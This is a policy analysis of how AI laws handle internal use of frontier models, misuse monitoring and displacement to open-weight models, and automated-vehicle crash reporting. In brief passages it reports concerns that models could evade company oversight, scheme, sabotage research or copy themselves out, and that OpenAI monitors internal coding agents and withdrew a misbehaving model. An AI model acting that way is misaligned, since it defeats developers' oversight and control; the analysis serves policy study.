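Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, deal with internal use: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that had been introduced in the Senate but not passed. They found the same three gaps in all four, to different degrees.

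One gap in scope is that the federal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The bill would require every developer of an advanced model to hand over materials on request, but its main sanction is a ban on releasing a model that doesn't comply, which would not affect a company with no plans to release. California and New York also define deployment as access for third parties. Both states have separate provisions on internal use, but one of these depends on the undefined word "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of time, or how far the company relies on the results.

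It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models. The Act applies to general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, which sounds like release. Kwon and Casper point to a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) that counts a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which includes using it internally. They conclude that the Act covers most internal models in operational use, since most need connections to tools and company data to be useful. Yet they also say that the EU's detailed model reports, which contain the evaluation results, are due only when a model goes on the market, so regulators mainly see a high-level safety framework for internal models. These two readings are hard to reconcile, because if the recital puts an internal model on the market, its detailed report should be due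 as well.

The second gap is that internal models can keep changing between fixed assessments. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be very different, but if the company judges each change to be minor, none of them requires a new disclosure. The company would eventually send its quarterly summary to California's government, but without the underlying test data.

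The third gap is in what regulators can find out. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. None of this happens with an internal model. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know the model existed. New York will require large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not the models they run. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit their protocols before they begin.

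| Rules | What release triggers | What applies to internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Detailed model report with evaluation results | Safety framework and incident reports, though the Act's reach is open to dispute |
| California SB 53 | Public transparency report | Published framework and confidential risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Public transparency report | As in California, plus registration of large developers |
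| Federal bill (not passed) | Ban on release without compliance | Duty to provide materials on request, with little means of enforcement |

Kwon and Casper base all this on the wording of the rules. That wording is good evidence that the rules don't fully cover internal use, but it doesn't show how companies have responded.

### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is already in force, covers internal use more fully than any other law. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and comply with a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three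 months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets the framework duty as requiring a company to explain, before it uses a model extensively, what assessments and safeguards are in place and why it considers them adequate. The text of the law requires somewhat less. The developer must describe how it "approaches" reviewing its assessments and safeguards when it decides on extensive internal use, but the law sets no standard for the review.

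The summaries were originally meant to be public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which examined the bill in August 2025, lists a provision on "internal use assessment publication". By September, lawmakers had dropped publication in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The summaries now go to the state in confidence and are exempt from the public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature anonymised information about critical safety incidents in an annual report, but the law doesn't require a similar report on the summaries.

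Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal through which companies file their summaries. Transformer reports that a single AI science adviser reviews them. The law doesn't prescribe what a summary must contain, and the adviser can't order a company to change anything. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told Transformer that "there's no way to know from the outside" what companies have filed. The filing requirement therefore gives one state office some information about internal use, but nobody else can judge how much.

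### When outside testers see the model

A developer could close much of the gap itself by having outsiders test a model before its staff start using it widely. METR asked for tests of dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, whether or not outsiders ran them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) called for companies to test for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, before any internal use.

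The best evidence on what companies do comes from a questionnaire by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies about twice a year. The institute asks companies whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad internal deployment", meaning that many teams had the model for normal use. For the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, OpenAI answered "after". The Chinese company Zhipu answered "partial", meaning that outside tests for scheming, situational awareness and hacking came before that deployment. xAI apparently had not commissioned any outside tests.

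When the Future of Life Institute repeated the question for its December 2025 edition, OpenAI again answered "after", this time about GPT-5. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, again answered "partial", and xAI appears to have moved to "before". Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part in the survey, but the published table has no answer from either to this question. In the newest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, OpenAI still answered "after", and one of the other four companies that returned the questionnaire answered "before". The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins.

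The companies supplied these answers themselves, and there are too few to describe an industry. The answers also cover only outside tests, so a company that answers "after" may have run its own tests first. Still, OpenAI had no obvious reason to give the less flattering answer three times unless it was true.

OpenAI's account of its internal requirements changed between 2025 and 2026. In both 2025 editions, it said that models with "Critical" capabilities, the highest level in its own safety policy, would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that internal use becomes a concern when a model's hacking ability reaches "High", the next level down. It said such a model might combine this ability with long-range autonomy to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. It also said it had begun to monitor its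 internal coding agents, using another model to read their full conversations and raise alerts. OpenAI was therefore paying more attention to internal use, although its outside tests still came late.

The questionnaire also asks whether a company has a written policy of telling the authorities if tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for acceptable risk, even if it won't release the model. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Without a firm commitment to report, a developer that finds a model too dangerous to release can keep using it internally, and may not have to tell anyone outside California's confidential channel.

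### What a release trigger rewards

Kwon and Casper argue that AI that replaces rare and expensive experts gives a company a large advantage, and they predict that companies will therefore arrange their activities to protect that advantage from regulation. If the rules focus on release, companies may keep their most capable systems in-house, where oversight is weakest.

Suppose a developer already uses a model internally and is deciding whether to release it as well, which would trigger a duty to evaluate its safety. Let V be the profit it expects from release, c the cost of the required tests and paperwork, and D the profit it loses while they delay the launch. The duty raises the threshold for release from V > 0 to V > c + D. If the tests and paperwork cost $5 million and delay the launch by three weeks, at $10 million a week in lost profit, c + D is $35 million. The developer would still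 release a flagship model with an expected profit of $1 billion, but it would keep a minor model with an expected profit of $20 million for internal use.

The models that stay inside are the ones hardly worth releasing, but these can include very capable models, because V counts the harm that a release does to the developer's own position. Suppose a model would bring in $1 billion in sales but also speed up rivals' research enough to cost the developer $980 million. Its release is worth only $20 million, and the duty now keeps it internal. So the argument is strongest for the models that are most useful for AI research, which are also among the ones regulators have most reason to worry about.

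In California, though, c and D are both small. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release, so the report itself need not delay the release. A system card that contains the required information counts as compliance, and the law does not prescribe any particular test. The EU requires actual evaluations, which cost more. Even there, the relevant cost is only what a company spends beyond the testing it would have done anyway.

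A release trigger may also encourage rushed tests. Once a product is ready to launch, each further week of testing costs sales, whereas a week of testing at the start of internal use would have cost much less. Some testing periods are short. In December 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before GPT-5's release was more than two weeks, the middle of five answer options. Three other companies reported more than three or more than five weeks for their own models. However, commercial pressure would produce short tests even without a law, and these figures include no earlier period for comparison.

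The wording of California's internal-use duty creates a different incentive, which is to assess less. The state receives a summary of "any assessment", so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. A company might assess its internal models less often, or relabel a worrying test as ordinary research rather than an assessment of catastrophic risk. The framework duty limits this, because a developer must carry out any regular assessments it promises, but the developer decides what to promise. Keeping the summaries confidential prevents the public from checking them, but it probably also makes companies more willing to write them. A cautious lawyer would advise against making an assessment that might end up in the newspapers, so the version of the bill that required publication would have given companies a stronger reason to look less closely.

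The dates give some reason to doubt that the laws created the pattern in the survey. OpenAI first said in July 2025 that its outside tests came after broad internal use. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. Company safety policies are a more plausible influence, since many of them already centred on testing before release, as METR had complained in January. The known intervals also don't suggest that models now stay inside the developer for longer. GPT-4 stayed inside for six months, before any of these laws, and Mythos Preview for six weeks, after SB 53 took effect. But this comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two models from two companies.

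### Why developers held models back in 2026

The decisions described below to withhold or withdraw a model are not evidence that an evaluation duty delayed a release or kept a model internal. Other reasons were given for them, and in some cases the duty could not have been the cause.

According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic said it did not sell Mythos Preview generally because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model had found thousands of such flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might give the same explanation, so Anthropic's actions are better evidence of its motives. It gave the model to selected cybersecurity partners and published a system card. California's definition of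 deployment includes making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If Mythos Preview is large enough to fall under SB 53, the limited release probably triggered the transparency report anyway, so keeping the model from the general public would have greatly reduced Anthropic's risk without removing its duty to report.

OpenAI withdrew its mathematics model from internal use because it could not control the model well enough. Transformer notes that the company had no legal duty to do so, and that it logged the model's misbehaviour, improved its safeguards and then restored the model. An employee wrote that the withdrawal had slowed OpenAI's own work. A wish to avoid release duties can't explain the withdrawal, because those duties don't cover internal use.

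The American government also restricted some models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, in June 2026, and that the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The order against Fable 5 was an export-control directive issued after the release, when any duty to evaluate the model beforehand would already have applied.

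A developer might also keep a large model internal because serving it to millions of customers would use computing power that the developer would rather use for research. OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows how quickly internal demand can grow. As reported, neither Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview nor OpenAI's for its mathematics model was based on this reason.

Of the reasons a company might keep a model internal, competition is the easiest to confuse with avoiding the evaluation duty. Delaney and colleagues predict that companies will become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because a release would help their rivals. If this forecast is right, companies will keep their best research models internal for longer, as Kwon and Casper predict, but they might have done so without any evaluation duty.

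## Misuse monitoring on hosted services, and downloadable models outside it

After a model's release, the developer's main defence against people using it for fraud, propaganda or hacking is to look for such use and close the accounts behind it. This works only where the developer can see the use, so someone who loses an account may be able to carry on unwatched elsewhere. OpenAI has described a few people who may have done so, but nobody has counted how many people do this.

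### What a developer can see

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that shows how much a developer can learn from activity on its own service. OpenAI closed a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer's account that together targeted young men in Indonesia. Its investigators could read the scammers' internal reports, which listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the sum the scammers hoped to take. They couldn't verify the scammers' claims about their income. In a Russian propaganda case, a single prompt produced seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57.

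Some business customers have agreements under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. The developer's computers still process every request, so an automatic filter can block one immediately. But without stored records, an investigator can't later connect a suspicious request with one from two weeks earlier. OpenAI pieced together some of its cases by making such connections.

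When a cloud company resells the model and runs it on its own machines, the cloud company holds the logs. The developer learns only what its contract entitles it to know or what the reseller chooses to share. With downloaded weights, there may be no logs, and the developer hears of misuse only if a user, a victim or a researcher gets in touch.

Many people also use a model through an agent built by another company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, whose developers publish safety evaluations. Only four agents had their own system card, and each of these agents came from the company that made its model. For 25 of the 30, the index found no published results from the company's own safety tests. The index used only public information,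 so some companies may have run tests without publishing them.

Testing the model alone misses much of what shapes an agent's behaviour, which also depends on its tools, its memory and how much it is allowed to do without asking. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the indexed products, runs only on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's business customers configure the agents themselves. Staufer and colleagues point out that the provider of such a platform can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model.

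| Channel | What the developer can see | Evaluations that normally reach it | Incident reports under the Californian and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or programming interface | Prompts, answers and account details | Tests of the model, and of a few agents | Developer reports what it discovers |
| Another company's agent built on the model | Requests to the model, but not everything the agent does with the answers | Tests of the model, rarely of the agent | Developer, if it finds out |
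| Service under an agreement not to keep data | Requests while it processes them | Tests of the model | Developer, with few stored records to search |
| Cloud reseller | Whatever the contract provides | Tests of the model | Developer, if the reseller tells it |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing, unless someone gets in touch | Tests of the original model, but not of altered copies | Developer, if someone tells it |

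The last column has the developer in every row because both state laws put duties only on model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. If the developer never discovers an incident, because the logs belong to a reseller or don't exist, California's 15-day deadline never starts. The law can therefore apply to a downloaded model without producing any reports about it.

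### Actors who use several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several companies' models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) gives three examples. A Russian group used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for another company's video model. Some Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to work on phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. And Anthropic had recently flagged an actor whose accounts OpenAI had already disrupted.

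None of these cases clearly shows displacement. The Russian group used two tools for different tasks, as an ordinary film-maker might. The actor in Anthropic's report may have moved after OpenAI intervened, or may have used both services all along. Even if it moved, it went to another monitored service, where Anthropic caught it.

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who later became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation, and OpenAI concluded that it had gone ahead without ChatGPT. In other requests, the user mentioned that the wider programme ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines.

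OpenAI doesn't know who or what wrote the final plan, so it isn't clear that local models did the work ChatGPT had refused. The programme's hundreds of staff could presumably have planned a smear campaign themselves, and the programme may have used local models no more after the refusal than before. The campaign also seems to have achieved little. The most-viewed image OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, although OpenAI had probably not found everything.

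OpenAI learned of the operation only because the user came back to ChatGPT for editing. If the user had moved entirely to a local model, OpenAI would not have found it. Threat reports can therefore identify people who use both monitored services and local models, but they miss people who have left monitored services for good, and a displacement rate has to include those people. OpenAI also competes with the makers of the Chinese models, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to their misuse.

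There is also evidence in the other direction. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so both groups disguised their location. They could have downloaded a Chinese model and used it unmonitored, but they chose a monitored foreign service, and OpenAI says it can't determine why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, or perhaps it was less work than running a model themselves.

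### The Grok restriction

Users of xAI's Grok image tool had been making sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. *Fortune* reported that researchers had found the tool producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour (Nolan, 2026). In January 2026 xAI restricted the tool on X but left another of its own channels open.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that people could still generate images without a subscription in the separate Grok app. TechSpot found that even on X, the restriction stopped free users only when they made their requests in public replies to Grok. They could still reach the same editing feature on X in other ways.

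X announced in the middle of the month that it would stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in this way, and would block such images where they are illegal. Matthews (2026) reported in *The Washington Times* that the announcement did not mention the separate Grok website. On 15 January he quoted Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, who said the website could still produce nudity "in ways that Grok on X cannot". Staff at The Verge, a technology news site, could also still edit images that day.

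So the standalone service stayed open for at least six days after the first restriction, counting the app on 9 January and the website on 15 January as a single channel. Nobody has established whether or when xAI closed it to this kind of use.

This is a clear coverage gap, and displacement was about as easy as it could be, because the substitute came from the same company, was free and needed no technical skill. No one published a count of such images from the app or the website before and after 9 January, so the displacement rate is unknown. One reason to expect a rate below 1 is that people on X could make the images directly in public replies. After that date, someone who wanted to humiliate a woman in front of her followers would have had to make the image elsewhere and then post it.

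### Communities removed from large platforms

The nearest measured comparison comes from social media, where researchers can follow people after a platform removes them. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities on the discussion site Reddit: r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, which was for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Leaders of each community set up a replacement website and urged members to move there.

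The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted separate straight lines to daily activity before and after the move, leaving out the 15 days on either side, and measured the jump between the lines. The fitted number of daily posts dropped from about 26,650 to 12,230 for the Trump community and from 4,840 to 2,190 for the Incels. In both cases, about 45% of the posting reappeared immediately on the new site, which would be a displacement rate of roughly 0.45.

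Over the whole period, the new sites were more active than those figures suggest. The dataset contains 2.95 million posts from the Trump community before the move and 2.67 million after it, or 90% as many. For the Incels, the total rose from 358,000 to 411,000. These totals are rough because some days of Reddit data were faulty. Much of the Trump community's recovery came from a surge of posting after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. The Incels' site had no such event and kept growing, as the community had on Reddit, though from a lower starting point.

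The number of people posting fell much further. About 80,000 users had posted in the Trump community on Reddit, and 38,500 posted on its new site. For the Incels, the number fell from 18,000 to 2,300. The new sites had more posts per user because they kept the enthusiasts and lost the casual visitors. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 Incels who had kept the same username. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and most of them posted less after the move, so the higher average does not show that the bans provoked people into posting more.

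Among the Trump supporters whom the researchers could trace, the share of posts that software rated as highly toxic rose by about 32%. Among the Incels it rose by about 10%, which could have been chance. Treating the 32% as extra harm per post gives a k of 1.32. With a displacement rate of 0.45, d·k is about 0.6, so toxic posting falls by about 40%. With the rate of 0.9 from the four-month totals, d·k is about 1.2, so toxic posting rises. This arithmetic is crude, and part of the 0.9 reflects a reaction to the Floyd protests, but it shows that whether a ban seems to have worked can depend on how long one watches.

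Both replacement sites were new, and members might also have gone to places the study didn't cover. A later study of Parler, a social network popular with the far right, addressed that problem. Amazon stopped hosting Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, which took the site offline for about six weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records from people the Nielsen Company pays to let it track their browsing. It compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble.

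| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |
| Displacement rate (second row divided by first) | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The rates are imprecise, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant net decrease in the use of fringe networks. The study measured visits but not tone, and it covered a period of unusual political excitement.

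Individuals who lost their accounts fared worse. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 well-known people, using Google searches and Wikipedia page views to measure interest in them wherever they posted afterwards. After a year, searches were 63% lower and page views 43% lower than for influencers whose bans came later. The effect was much smaller for the third who were most prominent before the ban, perhaps because their followers knew where to find them.

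The Parler and influencer results probably differ in large part because the two groups lost different things. Parler's users could switch to existing networks full of like-minded people, while a banned influencer also had to persuade an audience to move. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, a study of people who joined the fringe network Gettr, adds that users banned from Twitter become "wholly dependent on fringe alternatives", while other users can use both Twitter and Gettr.

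### How good the substitute is

A fraudster can use a downloaded model alone, and it works just as well if nobody else uses it. This suggests that displacement in AI would be higher than on Reddit, where communities shrank as they lost casual visitors. But running a capable model takes suitable hardware and some skill, whereas opening an account on Gab takes minutes. That difference suggests that displacement would be lower.

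The displacement rate also depends on how capable downloadable models are. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so hosted models can do some tasks that no downloadable model can do yet. Suppose an open model is good enough for half of the misuse that a hosted service blocks, and 40% of the people concerned would set it up. The displacement rate is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If a better open model raises the first figure to 90%, the rate rises to 0.36, even with no change to the hosted service. A rate measured this year may therefore underestimate next year's.

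The lag between closed and open models also limits how long a restriction can work. If open models match a particular ability six months after closed ones, blocking it on hosted services delays anyone willing to switch by six months. That may be long enough to repair the software flaws the ability would expose. The delay depends on the lag for the specific task, which can be much shorter than the lag on a general benchmark. The Chinese propaganda programme that OpenAI described, for example, was already using open models.

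*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. This research demonstration doesn't show that criminals have left hosted services, but it does mean that the weaker models they could switch to are no longer harmless. A weaker model may do less damage per use, but no developer can cut off a user who runs it on their own machine.

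### Who would report for an open model

Matias and Zhang's piece introduces a policy memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab that responds to New York's RAISE Act. They argue that developers of open-weight models are badly placed to observe incidents, so reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, including the companies that host a model, build agents on it or deploy those agents. They also want risk criteria to account for an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates, because the size of the training run doesn't indicate any of these.

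The case for a duty to report incidents is strongest where a business offers the model to the public. A firm that runs a downloaded model as a customer-service agent has logs and receives customer complaints, so it can report an incident about as easily as OpenAI can. Without such a duty, a firm that switched from a hosted model to a downloaded one, even just to save money, could take its incidents out of the developer's view.

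One objection to requiring incident reports for open models is that no single party can provide them. The developer doesn't see how the model is used and may be unable to tell what went wrong if someone downstream has altered it heavily. The person running it at home may be the one using it for fraud. Before the RAISE Act became law, Martin Ebers argued that it concentrated liability on developers who have little ability to predict or reduce downstream risks. He expected this to discourage open-source development while doing little for safety. New York's governor seems to have accepted part of this argument. According to a copy of her signing memo on Longterm Wiki, a developer's report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the developer's limitations.

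Ebers's objection is a good argument against making the developer answer for every copy, but a much weaker one against Matias and Zhang's proposal that each party report what it can see. One of the two remedies Ebers suggested was to regulate the entire value chain and divide responsibility fairly; the other was to wait until the risks are clearer. The main difficulty is the lone user with bad intentions, whom no reporting duty will reach. Reports of misuse by such users would have to come from victims, security researchers or the police.

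More reporters would also bring more paperwork, and small firms may not recognise their own incidents. Matias and Zhang note that there are no agreed standards for reporting or investigating AI incidents. They also believe the RAISE Act gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting, and propose infrastructure that would make reports cheaper to file.

According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York must set up a way for both developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The required items don't specifically include whether the model ran on a hosted service or from downloaded weights. Unless people mention this in the description, the state won't be able to tell from the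 reports whether incidents are moving from one to the other.

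## Crash reports for automated driving

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with driver-assistance systems. Each report has a field for which type of system was on, the kind of detail that New York's AI incident reports can omit. The reporting rules are stricter for self-driving cars, and California requires a permit only for those cars. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by classifying a system as driver assistance or testing it in another state. Tesla and Uber are the best-known examples, although the federal reporting requirement explains little of what either company did.

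### Two classes of system

The current version of the federal order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), classifies systems using a scale from the engineering society SAE. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human must remain "fully and continuously engaged". Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving because the system can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system drives without human help within certain limits, such as one city, and a Level 5 system does so without those limits.

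A prototype counts as automated driving if the finished system is meant to be automated, even if a safety operator is on board. Without this rule, most robotaxi tests could count as driver assistance, since a company usually starts with an employee behind the wheel. But the rule makes classification depend partly on what the company intends to build, which is harder to check than what the car does.

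NHTSA also covered driver assistance because it thought splitting the driving between car and driver was itself dangerous. Its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) gives drivers' overreliance on these systems as an example of foreseeable misuse that could amount to a safety defect.

### The reporting criteria since 2021

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) requires the companies it names to report a crash on a public road if the vehicle's driving automation system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. A narrower window would leave out crashes in which the system handed back control a few seconds too late. Later versions of the order changed the severity criteria but kept the 30-second window.

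| Version | Both classes | Automated driving only |
|---|---|---|
| Original, issued 29 June 2021 | Within one day, with an update on the tenth: death, hospital treatment, tow-away, air bag, or involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Every other crash, monthly |
| First amendment, 12 August 2021 | No change except a new web form | No change |
| Second amendment, 15 May 2023 | Five days if the only trigger is a tow-away or air bag; one day for the rest | No change |
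| Third amendment, 16 June 2025 | Five days: death, hospital treatment, air bag, or a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user | Five days: tow-away. Monthly: other crashes with damage above $1,000, or in which the car was the only vehicle or struck something |

The idea of a longer deadline came from the carmakers' association Auto Innovators (2021), which in November 2021 called the one-day limit "overly stringent" and proposed five days. A month later NHTSA (2021) had decided to accept five days for crashes involving tow-aways and air bags, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) says the industry had sought some of the 2023 changes. The same amendment also widened the duty to report by treating a system as "engaged" if the driver had tried to switch it on and the car had blocked the attempt.

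Early in 2025, some observers expected the new administration to repeal NHTSA's crash-reporting order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA kept the order but loosened its requirements. Companies no longer had to file monthly reports when they had nothing to report, and two companies no longer both had to report the same crash unless they had different information. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about under-reporting.

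In May 2026, NHTSA reviewed fourteen public comments and kept its crash-reporting criteria unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) rejects a proposal to drop Level 2 systems from the order, because reports on them had informed numerous investigations. The agency also declined to collect near misses, citing the extra burden on companies. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

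If a car backs into a post and does $400 of damage with an automated system on, the company must file a monthly report because the car was the only vehicle involved. If a driver-assistance system was on instead, the company does not have to report the crash. When a car with driver assistance on had to be towed, but nobody went to hospital and no air bag opened, the crash was reportable until 15 June 2025 but not afterwards. This change would have lowered the count of reported driver-assistance crashes even if people had driven exactly as before, and that fall would reflect neither displacement nor an improvement in safety.

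### California's permits and takeover reports

States can add their own duties. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) names California among the more demanding states because it requires several permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has required a permit for testing with a safety driver since 2014. Since 2018 it has also issued permits for testing without a driver and for general use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

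Permit holders must report collisions within ten days, and those testing on public roads have had to file a yearly report of disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails, or when safety requires the test driver to take immediate control. For 2016, Google's self-driving project reported 124 disengagements in about 636,000 miles, or one every 5,100 miles. Tesla reported 182 in 550 miles, or one every three miles.

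Tesla's miles came from a few cars over a short period. Companies also drive on different roads and decide for themselves which takeovers were needed for safety, so the figures don't show that Google's cars were 1,700 times safer. A cautious company that tells its drivers to intervene early will report more disengagements than one that lets the car carry on, and can therefore look less safe because its test drivers behave as a regulator would want.

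In April 2025 the department proposed replacing the yearly disengagement count with more detailed reports on events such as system failures, hard braking and cars that stop and block traffic. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police to send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its autonomous car appears to break a traffic rule.

### Tesla's cars as driver assistance

California's vehicle code treats a car as autonomous only if its systems can drive without active control or monitoring by a human. Tesla classes Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2, so its customers can use them without Tesla holding a testing permit, and Tesla doesn't report to the state when those customers take over from the system. Tesla's lawyers argued in 2020 correspondence with the department that even the version for city streets was Level 2, because the driver had to supervise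 it constantly.

Tesla held a permit for test cars, but for years after 2016 it reported few or no autonomous miles in California. In its letter for 2017, it said that it developed the technology through simulation, on test tracks and on roads elsewhere in the world. It also collected data from customers' cars in "shadow mode", in which the software computes how it would drive but doesn't control the car.

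Tesla's argument fits the wording of the code, and drivers do need to supervise the car, since they may crash if they stop watching. But Tesla had also told buyers for years that software updates would eventually make their cars drive themselves. A feature sold as a step towards autonomy is a borderline case if its class depends on the intended finished product, as in NHTSA's prototype clause, but Tesla has the better argument if the class depends on present capability. Either way, the car does the same thing on the road, so changing its class would relabel the activity without displacing it.

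The company's taxi services show the effect of permits more clearly. In June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat, and it has reported crashes there as automated driving. In the service it opened around San Francisco the next month, an employee sat in the driver's seat and used the supervised system. Texas did not require a state permit at the time, and Tesla lacked the California permits needed for a driverless service. California's rules therefore probably affected how Tesla operated. But they also put a person within reach of the steering wheel, which changed the activity itself and may have made it safer.

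A company gains less by relabelling its system as driver assistance under the federal order than in California, because the order also covers driver assistance. The company would escape only the tow-away and monthly reports. NHTSA expects the average automated-driving company to file 39 monthly reports a year and spend two hours on each, a total of 78 hours. At the $120 an hour that Auto Innovators considered realistic in 2021, that costs $9,360 a year. A company seems very unlikely to redesign a car to save that sum, though companies with large robotaxi fleets file many more reports than average, and bad publicity may matter more to them than paperwork.

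According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some companies misclassified crashes under earlier versions of the order, reporting driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa. A company trying to lighten its duties would only report automated driving as driver assistance, so errors in both directions look more like confusion than strategy. Outsiders can't easily check individual cases because companies may ask NHTSA to keep the system's name or version and the crash description confidential.

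### Uber's move to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. The Department of Motor Vehicles told it to stop the same day, but Uber kept going for a week. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued that the permit rules applied to cars that could drive without anyone monitoring them, and that Uber's cars weren't ready for that. He compared them to Teslas running Autopilot.

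The department regarded the Volvos as autonomous test vehicles. On 21 December it revoked the registrations of all 16 and offered to help Uber apply for a permit. The next day Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona. That state required no such permit, and its governor had publicly welcomed the company.

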